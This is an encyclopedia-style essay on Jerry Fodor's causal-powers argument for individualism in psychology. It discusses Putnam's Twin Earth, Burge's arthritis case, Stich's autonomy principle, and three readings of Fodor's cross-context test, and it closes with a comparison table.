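# Fodor's causal-powers argument and the cross-context test for individuating psychological states

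## Twin cases, mental content and individualism

Fodor's causal-powers argument, in the philosophy of mind, is about how a scientific psychology should sort mental states. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor published it in his book *Psychosemantics* (1987) and published a modified version in 1991. He held that if two people are physically identical from the skin inwards, psychology must put them in the same mental states, however much their surroundings differ. This view is called individualism, a label that comes from an opponent, Tyler Burge, in *Individualism and the mental* (1979).

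An intrinsic property is one that a thing has regardless of its surroundings and history. A relational property is one that it has partly because of how it stands to other things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* (2002) illustrates the difference with a penny. The penny's shape is intrinsic and its being in someone's pocket is relational, since an exact duplicate would have the same shape but could be anywhere. Two people count here as twins if they live in different environments but share every intrinsic physical property, which makes them atom-for-atom copies, unlike biological twins.

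Beliefs, hopes and fears have content, meaning that they represent the world as being some way. The belief that water is liquid at room temperature represents a substance as having a property, and it is true if the substance has that property. A belief's truth condition is what would have to be so for the belief to be true. Two thought experiments from the 1970s persuaded many philosophers that a person's intrinsic properties do not determine the contents of that person's beliefs, although most people would probably suppose that they do.

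### Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam set out the better known of the two in 1975. He imagined a planet elsewhere in the galaxy, Twin Earth, that matches Earth in nearly everything, down to a copy of each inhabitant. The exception is the liquid that falls as rain and fills the lakes, which is H2O on Earth but on Twin Earth has a long and quite different chemical formula that Putnam shortened to XYZ. This liquid, twin water, looks, tastes and quenches thirst just as water does. The case is set in 1750, when no chemist on either planet can tell the two liquids apart. Oscar, on Earth, uses the word "water" competently but doesn't know what water is made of. His twin makes the same sounds on the same occasions.

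Putnam claims that the two men's words refer to different stuff. Speakers in 1750 picked out water by its look and taste, but they meant the word to apply to whatever shared the underlying nature of the liquid in front of them, and that nature was H2O long before anyone discovered it. Oscar's twin has never had any contact with H2O, and it is hard to see how his word could refer to it. Since the two men do not differ internally, nothing inside them can be enough to fix what their words refer to, which Putnam put as the slogan that "'meanings' just ain't in the head".

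The story is flawed because human bodies consist largely of water, so a man from a planet without water could not be an exact copy of Oscar. The usual fix is to change the substance, but philosophers still use the water example. Putnam also imagined a Twin Earth where pots and pans are made of molybdenum, which people there call "aluminum", and neither metal has to be in anyone's body.

Putnam was writing about words. In *Other Bodies* (1982), Burge extended the result to thoughts and remarked that Putnam had not done so. When Adam, on Earth, thinks the words "There is some water within twenty miles, I hope", he hopes for water. His twin thinks the same words but hopes for twin water, so a nearby pond of H2O would satisfy only Adam's hope. The contrast is sharper in an example from Carruthers's *Content for psychology*, in which someone tells each twin, in the same words, that water is H2O,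 and each believes it. The twin on Earth then has a true belief and the other a false one.

Burge argued against a deflationary reading of the twin cases, on which "water" works like "this apple" or "here". Suppose Alfred looks at an apple and correctly believes that it is wholesome. If someone had swapped it beforehand for an identical-looking apple that was rotten inside, his belief would have been false, though nothing in him would have changed. Burge accepts that the content is the same in both situations and merely applies to a different apple. If "water" worked the same way, Oscar and his twin would be thinking the same thing about different liquids, and the case would show little about minds. Burge replies that "here" refers to a new place whenever the speaker moves, whereas "water", in English, refers to H2O wherever an English speaker uses it. This seems right about English, but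 it is less clear whether it settles how psychology should describe the twins. Burge notes that Fodor had adopted the deflationary view in 1980.

### The arthritis case

Burge's own 1979 thought experiment keeps the chemistry the same. A man who has had arthritis for years has many ordinary beliefs about it, such as that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, that stiffening joints are a symptom, and that it is better to have than liver cancer. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh. He tells his doctor, who replies that this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man accepts the correction and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

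Burge next asks the reader to imagine the man's life with one difference. The man has the same physical history from birth, the same diseases and sensations, and he hears and utters the same word forms up to the moment he reports his fear. The difference is that doctors, dictionary-makers and informed laymen in his community use "arthritis" for a wider range of rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh.

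In the imagined situation, nobody has taught the man a word that means arthritis, and he could not have acquired the concept any other way. So he does not believe that he has arthritis in his thigh. He believes something else, which he expresses in the same words and which may well be true. Burge concludes that the man's mental contents differ between the two situations, although his body and its history, described without reference to his society, are the same in both.

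Burge compares one man with himself as he might have been, but the two versions can be treated as twins, and Carruthers retells the story with two people in two communities. Burge's argument applies more widely than Putnam's. Twin Earth has a different liquid for the thoughts to be about, whereas in Burge's story the same diseases exist in both situations and only other people's use of a word varies. Burge made the same case for thoughts about sofas and contracts, so the result does not depend on anything peculiar to chemical substances.

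Some philosophers resist both stories. Gabriel Segal, whose replies the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, finds it odd to credit a man with the concept of arthritis when he thinks that it can occur in the thigh. He thinks it is better to say that the man has a concept of his own and has mistakenly attached the English word to it. Against Putnam, Segal points out that people have reasoned and acted with the concepts of phlogiston and witches, although nothing in the environment corresponded to them. If such replies succeed, the everyday contents of beliefs never depended on the environment, and Fodor's problem does not arise. Fodor, however, granted that beliefs as common sense sorts them differ between twins.

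The twins differ in broad content, which is what a mental state represents when that depends partly on the thinker's environment. Broad content determines the conditions under which the state is true. Oscar's belief that water is wet has broad content. Narrow content would depend only on the thinker's intrinsic properties, so twins would necessarily share it. The usual candidate is whatever Oscar and his twin have in common when each says "water is wet".

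### Two ways of sorting beliefs

Everyday psychology explains what people do by what they believe and want. Stephen Stich (1978) gives an example in *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis*. Jones is watching television, holding a lottery ticket. When the announcer reads out the winning number, Jones jumps up and rushes to the telephone, because he believes that he has won and must contact the lottery commission promptly to collect, and he wants the money. The explanation depends on the content of his beliefs, since he would have stayed in his chair if he had believed that his number had lost.

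Suppose Jones has a twin on another planet who holds a ticket in a lottery there. The same neurons fire in the twin's head, the same muscles contract, and he too rushes to the telephone. But his belief is about himself and his own lottery, so it could be false while Jones's is true, if the announcer on his planet had misread the number. The two men are therefore in different mental states if we sort beliefs by their truth conditions, but in the same state if we sort by brain events and bodily movements.

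Philosophers usually state the difficulty in terms of supervenience. Egan's *Must Psychology Be Individualistic* (1991) gives a rough definition, on which one type of state supervenes on another when two things cannot differ in the first without differing in the second. Local supervenience is the claim that individuals cannot differ in some property without differing in their intrinsic physical properties. Crawford's *Relational Properties, Causal Powers and Psychological Laws* (2003) makes this exact using possible worlds. If an individual has the property F in one possible world, then a duplicate of that individual in any other world also has F. Mass meets this condition but weight does not, because a duplicate of a brick on the Moon has the same mass as the original on Earth but weighs much less. If Putnam and Burge are right, broad content also fails the condition.

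Every science has a taxonomy, a scheme for sorting what it studies into the kinds that its laws mention. Psychology's laws, the reasoning goes, should mention the properties by which thoughts cause behaviour. The immediate causes of bodily movements are events in the brain and nerves, and those events have their effects because of their internal properties. So the properties of thoughts that matter to behaviour should locally supervene on the body. Truth conditions do not, so psychology should not classify thoughts by them.

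Crawford presents this reasoning in order to reject it, and one of Fodor's own examples shows that it cannot rest on a general rule against relational properties. Astronomers have laws about planets, so being a planet is a taxonomic property in astronomy. It is also a relational property, since a physically identical lump of rock drifting alone through space is not a planet. Common-sense judgments about the twins also conflict. People tend to say that a true belief and a false one cannot be the same belief, but when they hear the whole story of Oscar and his twin, they hesitate to call the two men psychologically different, because either would drink a glass of the other's liquid without noticing.

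### Stich's principle of autonomy

Stich had pressed the conflict nine years before *Psychosemantics* appeared, basing it on what he called the principle of psychological autonomy. According to this principle, if engineers could build a living, atom-for-atom replica of a person, the person and the replica would share every property that can play a role in an explanatory psychological theory. In other words, such properties must supervene on the organism's current, internal physical properties, so a difference in history or surroundings alone cannot change them.

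An obvious objection is that the original may remember seeing the Watergate hearings on television, while a replica built years later can only seem to remember seeing them. Stich accepts the point and answers that remembering is a hybrid of seeming to remember and a fact about the past, and that the fact about the past makes no difference to what the person goes on to do. Knowledge is similar. A student writes in an examination that there is no greatest prime number because he believes it. If his informant had only been guessing, the student would have written the same answer without knowing it was true.

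To show that beliefs conflict with the principle, Stich needed the further premise that a true belief and a false one are never the same belief. He then considered four pairs of physical duplicates. Stich correctly believes that he has tasted a 1962 Château d'Yquem, while a replica made a moment ago believes the same of himself and is wrong. A man whom technicians freeze this afternoon and thaw in Iceland a century or two later still believes that it is the twentieth century and that there are strawberry farms nearby. Stich's double on a distant planet says "Saul Kripke was born in Nebraska" about a local philosopher of that name, who was born somewhere else. In 1700 an ancestor of Stich's hears that lizards dissolve in water, which is false, while the ancestor's twin hears the same words on a planet where some lizards do dissolve in twin water. In each pair the beliefs differ in truth value,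 so by the premise they are different beliefs. But duplicates share all their explanatory properties, so having the belief in question is not one of those properties. This conclusion applies to nearly all beliefs about oneself and a large share of those about where and when one is.

Critics of the premise about truth values pointed out to Stich that if Jones and Smith each believe that he himself will win the next presidential election, it is natural to say that they have the same belief, though at most one of them can be right. Stich conceded that intuition could not support the premise, and based it instead on a theory that beliefs are relations between a person and an abstract object, such as a proposition, which represents the world as being a certain way. This concession allows others to classify beliefs differently, so that duplicates believe the same thing. Stich doubted that this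 would help. He argued that whatever duplicates share in his four cases has no truth value and refers to nothing, and that such a state is not a belief.

In 1978, Stich offered little support for the autonomy principle beyond remarking that he had yet to find a psychologist who did not think it obviously true. A little over a decade later, in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax* (reprinted 2011), he acknowledged that he had taken it to be obvious and widely shared. His 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* had defended the principle with the replacement argument, in which an exact replica takes a person's place without knowing about the switch. The replica would do everything the person would have done. Since psychology aims to explain behaviour, and the switch leaves behaviour unchanged, anything lost in the switch, such as the person's real past or his dealings with particular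 people and substances, plays no part in explaining it.

This argument has strong intuitive appeal, but how much it proves depends on what counts as behaviour. The replica may sign the papers for the sale of the missing man's car with the same movements of the pen, but he will not have sold the car, because it was never his to sell. The argument works only if behaviour is something like bodily movement, and a critic who thinks that psychology explains actions such as selling a car can reject it. The replica also steps into the original's own surroundings, whereas Oscar and his twin live in different ones. Applying the argument to the twins therefore requires a further argument that behaviour in the same surroundings is the right thing to compare.

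Stich was comfortable with this conclusion. Under the influence of W. V. Quine, he had long doubted that meaning and content belonged in science, and he thought that cognitive psychology would do better without them. Fodor thought that the collapse of belief-desire psychology would be, in words that Stich quotes, "the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species". But he agreed with Stich that psychology should classify twins together. He could not rely on what psychologists found obvious, since Burge and others flatly denied that explanatory psychology is limited to the properties that twins share. He therefore looked for an argument that a scientific psychology must count twins as the same, based on how sciences in general classify things by what they can cause.

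## Fodor's 1987 argument from causal powers

Fodor sets out the argument in the second chapter of *Psychosemantics*, "Individualism and Supervenience". Most philosophers who wanted to save belief-desire psychology from Stich's conclusion denied either that beliefs differ between twins or that a science of the mind needs states that twins share. As Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991) point out in *Staving Off Catastrophe*, their review of the book, Fodor instead granted the difference in beliefs, at least for the sake of argument, and went out of his way to defend the need for shared states. He therefore accepted that a scientific psychology cannot sort beliefs exactly as common sense does. This did not worry him much, because he wanted to keep a psychology whose states both cause behaviour and represent the world, and he thought psychology could have such states even if it classified them differently.

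### The argument step by step

Sciences explain events by bringing them under laws. A toy truck speeds up because something pushes it, and the relevant law relates its acceleration to the force and the truck's mass, not to its colour or its owner. Fodor infers that a science needs to classify things in a way that "distinguishes between things insofar as they have different causal properties" and groups them insofar as they have the same ones. He calls this his methodological point and summarizes it by saying that "categorization in science is characteristically taxonomy by causal powers".

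A causal power is a capacity to produce effects. A sugar cube that nobody puts in tea is still soluble, because it would dissolve if somebody did. Comparing the powers of two things therefore requires considering what each would do, as well as what it has done. By Fodor's criterion, two things have the same causal powers if they have the same effects across all "nomologically possible" contexts, meaning circumstances the laws of nature allow.

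Fodor adds a metaphysical point, that "causal powers supervene on local microstructure". A thing's local microstructure is the arrangement of its own small parts. For mental states, he takes the relevant structure to be neural, so two people's thoughts can't differ in what they are able to cause unless their brains differ.

Pei (2002), in *Mental States and Psychological Explanation*, reconstructs the reasoning in five steps. If we spell out the part about twins, it comes to seven:

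1. Psychology aims to explain behaviour by its causes.
2. Any science that aims at causal explanation sorts states by their causal powers, so states with the same causal powers belong to the same kind.
3. Therefore, psychology must put two mental states in the same kind if they have the same causal powers.
4. The causal powers of a person's mental states supervene on that person's neural structure.
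5. Twins have the same neural structure.
6. Therefore, the corresponding mental states of twins have the same causal powers.
7. Therefore, psychology must put the corresponding mental states of twins in the same kinds.

Two states correspond here if the same things happen in the two brains, as with the thoughts that Oscar and his twin each express by saying "water is wet".

Step 3 follows from 1 and 2 only if premise 2 has no exceptions. The word "characteristically" allows exceptions, and psychology might be one. Fodor needs a stronger claim, and he makes it elsewhere in the chapter. The philosopher Frances Egan, in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic*, quotes his claim that "individuation in science is always individualistic". In another respect, premise 2 can be weaker than it may sound. The argument only requires that things with the same causal powers go into the same kind, not that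 things with different powers go into different kinds. Jupiter can hold much heavier moons than Mercury can, and astronomers call both of them planets.

Step 6 follows from 4 and 5 if the supervenience claim covers people in different surroundings. A claim limited to duplicates living on Earth would not be enough, because Oscar's twin does not live on Earth. Step 7 follows from 3 and 6 as long as "causal power" means the same thing in both, which some critics deny.

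So the argument is valid on a charitable reading, and its success depends on premises 2 and 4, mainly on premise 4. As Egan observes, the methodological point leaves open which properties can be causal powers. Suppose there were a causal law of psychology that mentioned broad content, such as a law about what people do when they want water. Sorting thoughts by their broad content would then sort them by their causal powers. Someone could accept premise 2 in full and still hold that twins are in different mental states, a position that only premise 4 rules out.

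The plausibility of premise 4 depends partly on what a causal power is. Pei distinguishes two accounts. Some philosophers think that calling sugar soluble attributes to it the internal state that explains why it dissolves. If so, premise 4 is easy to establish, since duplicates share all their internal states. Others think that calling sugar soluble says only that it would dissolve if someone put it in water. On that account premise 4 needs a defence, because a thing's surroundings might help determine what it would do.

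The conclusion also doesn't establish everything Fodor wants. It implies that psychology must classify twins together, which Stich already believed, but not that the states they share have any content. For that, Fodor needs the further premise that intentional psychology classifies states by their intentional content, meaning by what they represent. Baker (1994) makes this premise explicit in *Content and Context* when she lays out the later version of the argument. Anyone who accepts the premise, and accepts that twins belong together, has to find some content for them to share, but Stich could reject it.

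### H-particles and T-particles

Fodor supports the argument with an invented example from physics. He defines every particle in the universe as an H-particle whenever a particular dime of his is heads up, and as a T-particle whenever it is tails up. He can therefore change every particle from one kind to the other by turning over the dime.

An electron in the Sun is an H-particle while Fodor's dime is heads up, and it becomes a T-particle as soon as he turns the coin over. Its mass and charge stay the same, and so does everything it would do near a proton or in a magnetic field. Light takes about eight minutes to travel from the Earth to the Sun, so no influence from the coin could have reached the electron by the time it becomes a T-particle.

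These predicates are clear, and they are easy to apply if you can see the dime. Fodor objects that a particle physics that used them to explain things would be "mad". Physicists, like all other scientists, look for causal explanations, and whether something is an H-particle or a T-particle "is irrelevant to its causal powers".

Fodor thinks broad content is like this. Suppose twin water had filled the lakes and rivers around Oscar all his life, and everything inside him had been just as it is. On Putnam's and Burge's view, his thoughts would then have been about twin water. Fodor thinks their causal powers would still have been the same, just as the electron's stay the same, and that describing them as thoughts about twin water would only state a fact about the lakes. Classifying them as a different kind of thought for this reason would be the same mistake as sorting particles into H-particles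 and T-particles.

The H-particle and twin-water cases differ in at least two ways. The definition of an H-particle affects everything made of particles, but only some things can have beliefs about twin water. As Pei notes, moving an object to Twin Earth is not enough to make it believe that twin water quenches thirst, because it also has to be the right sort of thing inside. This does not help Fodor's opponents much, since Oscar and his twin are both the right sort of thing inside, and only where they live is left to distinguish their thoughts. A more promising difference is that Oscar has a long causal history with water, which he has been drinking and talking about since childhood, whereas the electron has not interacted with the dime. Fodor has to say that this history matters to psychology only through the traces it leaves in Oscar, and that Oscar's twin has the same traces. He may be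 right, but the dime example does not show this, because the dime leaves no traces in the particles.

A defender of the odd physics might insist that the particles differ in their powers, because H-particles cause H-interactions and T-particles cause T-interactions. Fodor brings up this defence because he thinks his opponents make the same move when they say that Oscar's thoughts cause him to ask for water while his twin's cause him to ask for twin water. Egan agrees that the move fails in both cases as it stands, since effects of different kinds may have causes of the same kind in different surroundings. The defender of H- and T-particles would have to show that the interactions really are of different kinds, and that a difference between the particles explains this better than the position of a coin does. Burge's side has to show the same sort of thing about the twins, but it starts from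 a better position, because people already described actions in ways that depend on the surroundings, whereas nobody spoke of H-interactions before Fodor's example.

Egan thinks Fodor has misdiagnosed what is wrong with the invented physics. Classifying particles by their relation to something else is fine in principle, but the distinction between H- and T-particles seems to "do no genuine explanatory work". Ordinary physics already explains everything that H- and T-particle physics explains, and the new predicates merely redescribe it. If someone could show the same of broad content, psychology should give it up too. But showing this would require examining what psychologists explain and how, and no general principle about science could settle it beforehand.

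Fodor and Egan disagree less about the coin than it first appears. Fodor does not think the predicates fail merely because they are relational, as his remarks on planets show. The predicates neither mark a difference in causal powers nor explain anything new, so we cannot use the example to decide which failing is the important one. The answer matters for the twins, however. If Fodor is right that it is the first, broad content is threatened as soon as we know that duplicates have the same causal powers, whereas if Egan is right that it is the second, we have to look at the explanations.

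Some explanations do seem to favour Fodor. Egan discusses the philosopher Brian Loar's case of a diary whose author may have lived on Earth or on Twin Earth. One entry reads: "No swimming today; the water is too rough." We explain the author's decision by saying that she thought the water was rough and thought that people should not swim in rough water. This explanation seems complete even though we don't know which liquid she had in mind. If we insisted on one explanation for H2O and another for XYZ, we would apparently lose a generalisation that covers both. Egan expects that psychology will most likely classify twins together for reasons of this sort, and denies only that Fodor has shown that it must.

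### Individualism, solipsism and supervenience

Fodor uses the name "methodological individualism" for the requirement that psychology sort mental states by their causal powers. The name is unfortunate because individualism in Burge's sense is the view that twins must be in the same psychological states, which Fodor's doctrine does not imply. As Crawford quotes him, it "does not prohibit the relational individuation of mental states". A relational property can count in a scientific classification as long as it affects causal powers.

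Fodor's example is the relational property of being a planet. Being a planet affects the path that a lump of rock takes, and the path determines what the rock can bump into, so astronomers are entitled to use the property. Fodor does not think such cases are rare. In 1991 he wrote that "taxonomy by relational properties is ubiquitous in the sciences". Baker asks whether Fodor can consistently hold this view while rejecting broad content.

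Methodological individualism differs from methodological solipsism, the doctrine Fodor had defended in 1980, which holds that psychology should classify mental states without regard to their semantic properties, such as whether they are true and what they refer to. If referring to H2O gave a thought a causal power that it would otherwise lack, a methodological individualist could classify thoughts by whether they refer to H2O, but a methodological solipsist could not.

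Local supervenience, which Burge denies and Fodor hopes to establish for psychological states, is a separate doctrine because it rules out both semantic and non-semantic differences between twins. Methodological individualism alone does not entail it. Someone could agree that psychology must sort states by their causal powers and still argue that the liquid in the lakes affects the causal powers of thoughts, much as the presence of a star affects those of a rock.

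Crawford complains that Fodor distinguishes individualism from solipsism but keeps conflating individualism with local supervenience. In the 1991 paper, for instance, Fodor writes that "individualism is true and local supervenience is preserved. End of story." The planet example shows why this is a mistake. A duplicate of the Earth that drifted through empty space would not be a planet or move in an ellipse. If being a planet affects a thing's causal powers, then the Earth and its duplicate have different causal powers despite having the same microstructure, and the metaphysical point is false in its general form. Fodor could reply that the duplicate has the same powers as the Earth, since it too would move in an ellipse if it were near a star. But then it is hard to see how being a planet affects causal powers, as Fodor needs it to if astronomers are to be entitled to use the property.

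Fodor would be safer defending the metaphysical point only for minds, which is all that premise 4 asserts. He would then have to explain why thoughts are unlike planets in this respect, and Crawford thinks that he never does. Crawford argues that Fodor shows, at most, that the relational properties of thoughts that distinguish the twins in Putnam's and Burge's stories do not affect the thoughts' causal powers. It does not follow that no relational property of a thought affects its causal powers. For example, an admirer of Elvis Presley may ask a man for his autograph because she is looking at someone who has Elvis's appearance. Crawford thinks that this relation between her and something outside her belongs in a psychological law.

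The inference Crawford describes is certainly bad. It is less clear whether it is Fodor's only one, because the chapter also contains a line of thought that would apply to any feature of the environment.

### The argument from mechanisms

Suppose that the thoughts of Oscar and his twin differed in their causal powers. The two men differ only in their surroundings, so the surroundings would have to be responsible. Fodor holds that when one thing affects the causal powers of another, some law or mechanism must connect them. In Pei's example, an iron bar near a magnet acquires the power to attract pins because something changes in the bar. We know roughly what the mechanisms are for people. The environment affects what a person does by affecting his nervous system, as when light reaches the retina or sound reaches the ear. But Oscar and his twin have exactly similar nervous systems, and the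 liquid in the lakes has no other way to affect the causal powers of their thoughts. The supposition must therefore be false.

Fodor's principle is that "you can't affect the causal powers of a person's mental states" without affecting the person's physiology. He thinks that denying it means believing in "crazy causal mechanisms", such as one by which a dime on Earth changes what an electron in the Sun can do without changing the electron itself. Pei suggests that this rests on the idea that causation is local, meaning that a cause can have a distant effect only through a chain of events, each next to the one before.

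Fodor gives an example, which he credits to the philosopher Ned Block, of a psychologist who studies why people prefer the foods they do. Two men are physically identical, and both would say that they prefer "brisket" to gruel, but their communities apply the word to slightly different things. If we follow Burge, the two men have different preferences, and the psychologist has to list linguistic community alongside genes and early training as a source of variation in people's tastes. Fodor thinks it is mad to suppose that a man's linguistic community could in itself determine what he likes to eat. The example has some force if we imagine the two men with plates in front of them, but less if we imagine them ordering by name from a butcher.

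This reasoning also lies behind Fodor's warning that "if mind/brain supervenience goes, the intelligibility of mental causation goes with it". If two people could differ in what they think without any difference in their brains, the difference in thought would either act on their muscles by a route that bypassed the nerves or have no effect on what they did. If thoughts supervene on brains, every difference in thought comes with a difference in the brain that can affect behavior. Fodor called supervenience "the best idea that anyone has had so far" about how mental causation is possible.

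If the argument is sound, Fodor has an answer to Crawford, because the argument does not depend on which relational property is in question. The claim about physiology is hard to dispute. Fodor's opponents have instead questioned the assumption that the environment can make a difference to a thought's causal powers only by acting on the thinker. Burge and Egan reply that the environment may bear on how we classify a thought without causing any change in it.

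It is unclear how strong the conclusion is meant to be. Jones and colleagues point out that Fodor advertises the argument as metaphysical, then says that what looks like a central premise is neither conceptual nor metaphysical, but a contingent fact about how God made the world. One possible reading is that the need for some mechanism is metaphysical, while which mechanisms exist is a question for physiology. The conclusion would then hold only where physiology works as it does here. That is weaker than local supervenience as Crawford defines it, which compares duplicates in any possible worlds, but it is probably enough for a working psychologist. It also covers Burge's arthritis case, since a community that used the word "arthritis" more broadly would break no law of nature. It is less clear that it covers Twin Earth, because the laws of chemistry may not allow a liquid with a long and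 complicated formula to behave just like water.

Jones, Mulaire and Stich do not claim to have understood this part of the chapter, and they report that Fodor had recently told them he was not always sure how the arguments were supposed to work. They also think that Fodor's argument for supervenience matters less than one might expect, because Twin Earth threatens belief-desire psychology only if a scientific psychology has to respect supervenience. If the argument fails, and nobody has a better one, the threat he set out to contain disappears.

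## The cross-context test

In *Psychosemantics*, Fodor raises an obvious objection to his own claim that the causal powers of mental states supervene on neural structure. Suppose Oscar says "Bring water" to someone on Earth, and his twin makes the same sounds to someone on Twin Earth. Oscar gets a glass of H2O and his twin gets a glass of XYZ. The thoughts behind the two requests are neurally identical, but they produce different effects. If a causal power is a capacity to produce effects, it seems the thoughts must have different causal powers.

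Fodor replied that we should compare causal powers "across contexts rather than within contexts", a phrase of his that Baker quotes. In his example, you can lift a chair that stands loose on the floor, and I can't lift it after someone has nailed it down. This doesn't show that your biceps are stronger than mine. To find out whether they are, we have to compare what each of us could do with the loose chair, and then with the nailed one. Roughly, our biceps have the same causal powers if, for any object and any context, either we can both lift the object in that context or neither of us can.

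The same reasoning is supposed to deal with the two glasses. *Examination of Fodor's Across-Context Test in Favour of Individualism* (Mahdavi and Zakeri, 2018) sets out the two conditionals Fodor relied on. If Oscar had said "Bring water" on Twin Earth, he would have got XYZ, and if his twin had said it on Earth, he would have got H2O. Both are true, because a hearer on either planet would take the visitor for a local. So the men receive different liquids because they spoke in different places, and, as with the nails and my arms, we can't infer from this that their thoughts differ.

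To apply the test, we need to know what a context is, and this is hard to say. Mahdavi and Zakeri argue that Fodor can't mean only the place where someone is, since he accepts that if Oscar were taken to Twin Earth and stood in front of a pool of XYZ, Oscar would falsely think "This is water". Oscar's thought would still be about the liquid he grew up with. They conclude that a context must include something like a history of learning a particular language.

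Oscar's history of learning English creates a difficulty for the cross-context test. If that history is part of his context, flying him to Twin Earth doesn't put him in his twin's context, and Fodor's two conditionals no longer compare the men in the same circumstances. If it isn't, Oscar brings it with him wherever he goes, and some of his effects may depend on it.

### Three readings of the test

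Fodor never settled on one formulation. Baker finds evidence for three in what he wrote, which we can call the substitution, interaction and every-context readings. For any two things x and y, they are as follows:

- **Substitution:** x and y have the same causal powers if and only if x, had it taken y's place, would have had all the effects that y in fact had.
- **Interaction:** x and y have the same causal powers if and only if x would have had all the effects that y in fact had, if x had interacted with the things that y interacted with, or with their counterparts.
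- **Every-context:** the causal powers of x and y are the same if and only if x has no effect in any context that y would lack there.

The interaction reading comes from a footnote to Fodor's 1991 paper, and the every-context reading from the passage about biceps.

Fodor needs a reading of the test on which the twins' thoughts have the same causal powers, or else psychologists could sort thoughts by their broad content. On the same reading, a planet and a duplicate that isn't a planet must have different causal powers, because he allows astronomers to classify things as planets. Baker argues that no reading gives both results.

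Baker imagines two physically identical rocks. One is a planet revolving around a star. The other isn't a planet, but the distribution of matter in the universe keeps it, at least for a time, in an elliptical orbit. The example is slightly awkward because the two paths have the same shape. A duplicate drifting in a straight line would show more clearly what being a planet is supposed to contribute, and her argument would work just as well.

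Suppose the rocks change places, as the substitution reading requires. The duplicate now orbits the star, which makes it a planet, and it has all the effects the original planet had. The two rocks therefore have the same causal powers, and being a planet makes no difference to those powers. Baker says this reading would exclude every relational property and is almost a paraphrase of Stich's replacement argument.

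The twins' requests are less straightforward. In his twin's place, Oscar gets XYZ, as his twin did, so if we judge only by the liquid that arrives, their thoughts have the same causal powers. But each thought also causes a request. If Oscar arrives on Twin Earth without noticing, he still speaks English, so he asks for water, and his hearer misunderstands him and brings XYZ. His twin, in the same place, asked for XYZ and got it. If we count these as different effects, Oscar's thought does not have all the effects that his twin's had.

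So Baker's claim that no relational property can pass on the substitution reading is too strong, unless we refuse to count effects described in this way. The claim does hold for properties that depend on a thing's present surroundings, such as being a planet, which a rock loses when you take it away from its star. But a thing keeps its past when it moves, and some effects depend on the past. Stich's replica signs the papers but cannot sell the original man's car, because he lacks that man's past. Baker relies on the same point later, when she assumes that speakers who change places take the truth conditions of their beliefs with them.

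On the interaction reading, Baker counts gravitational pull as an interaction. If the duplicate had interacted with everything the planet interacted with, it would have revolved around the star and been a planet, so the rocks again have the same causal powers. But she gets the opposite result for broad content. She describes two women who are duplicates and live in communities that apply the word "jade" to different ranges of stones. Neither woman has encountered the stones, and each learned the word from a teacher who hadn't either. The teachers could also be duplicates, in which case the two learners have had exactly similar interactions and still mean different things.

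That verdict depends on letting counterparts stand in for the things themselves. If one learner had spent her life talking to the same people as the other, she would have belonged to the other community and learned its word. Likewise, if Oscar had met everything his twin met from infancy onwards, he would have grown up asking for twin water, and their requests would not differ. If he meets only what his twin meets today, he still asks for water but gets XYZ.

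The substitution and interaction readings also share a fault that has nothing to do with twins. Both test only whether x would have had the effects that y *in fact* had. Suppose two wine glasses of the same shape and weight, one ordinary and one toughened, stand on a shelf until somebody melts them down, and nobody ever drops either. If the toughened glass had stood in the other's place, it would have had the same effects, such as pressing on the shelf. So these readings come close to giving the two glasses the same causal powers, although the ordinary one would have shattered if dropped on a stone floor and the toughened one wouldn't. The biceps criterion avoids this because it covers contexts that never arise, so the every-context reading is the most promising for Fodor.

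Baker gives no verdict on the rocks for this reading, but being a planet fails the test here too. Each rock would go into orbit if placed in turn at the same distance from the same star, with the same speed and direction, and neither would in empty space. Because the rocks are duplicates, they will behave alike in exactly the same circumstances, at least if the laws of nature do not depend on which rock is which. So there is no context in which one has an effect that the other lacks. Even an instrument that detected planets would not separate them, since in any one context both rocks would be planets or neither would.

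When the twins ask for "water", both get H2O on Earth and both get XYZ on Twin Earth, so their thoughts might seem to have the same causal powers. But the every-context reading also covers contexts with better-informed hearers, and Burge described one in 1989, which Mahdavi and Zakeri recount. A man named Smith has followed both twins' lives closely enough to know which planet each comes from. He serves drinks on a spaceship that carries equal amounts of H2O and XYZ. When Oscar asks for "water", Smith brings him H2O, and when his twin makes the same sounds, Smith brings him XYZ. The men are in the same context, but their requests have different physical effects, so Burge concludes that they differ in causal powers by Fodor's own test. He objects that Fodor considered only contexts in which people misunderstand the traveller.

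Mahdavi and Zakeri defend the test with four objections to this case:

1. Burge traces differences in the twins' behaviour to differences in their contexts, but here he has put them in the same context.
2. The contexts are not really the same, because the two men learned to speak in different places.
3. Burge owes an account of how a relational property of someone's thought could make other people treat him differently.
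4. Even if the twins behave differently, it doesn't follow that their thoughts have different causal powers.

The first two objections don't fit together well, since one assumes that the contexts are the same and the other denies it. The first also misses Burge's view that content depends on a person's long history of dealings with the world, not on where the person is at the moment. The third is more serious. Smith acts on what he believes about the two men, so if he had mixed up his records, he would have brought each of them the wrong drink even though neither request had changed. Smith's information, rather than a power of Oscar's thought, seems to explain the choice of liquid.

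Burge could answer that the effects of speech usually depend on what the hearer knows, and that Smith's information is about something real. But then too many properties would become causal powers. Baker quotes Fodor as allowing that it is possible in nature to build a detector "for any contingent property". Imagine two physically identical coins, one of which was once in Napoleon's pocket. A dealer with reliable papers pays more for that one. If contexts may include such a dealer, then having been in Napoleon's pocket affects the coin's causal powers, and Fodor's requirement that sciences sort things by their causal powers excludes hardly any fact about a thing's history. Fodor would need a reason to exclude the dealer, and the every-context reading doesn't provide one.

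The table lists the verdicts, with separate ones for the twins' requests based on what arrives and on what each man asks for. Two of the verdicts are Baker's. The others are inferences from her definitions and use Burge's spaceship as one of the contexts.

| Reading | Planet and duplicate rock | Requests, judged by the liquid that arrives | Requests, judged by what each man asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
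| Substitution | Same powers (Baker) | Same powers if hearers know nothing of Twin Earth (inferred) | Different powers (inferred) |
| Interaction | Same powers (Baker) | Same powers if hearers know nothing of Twin Earth (inferred) | Same powers if the shared interactions go back to infancy, otherwise different (inferred) |
| Every-context | Same powers (inferred) | Different powers if a context may include someone like Smith, otherwise the same (inferred) | Different powers (inferred) |

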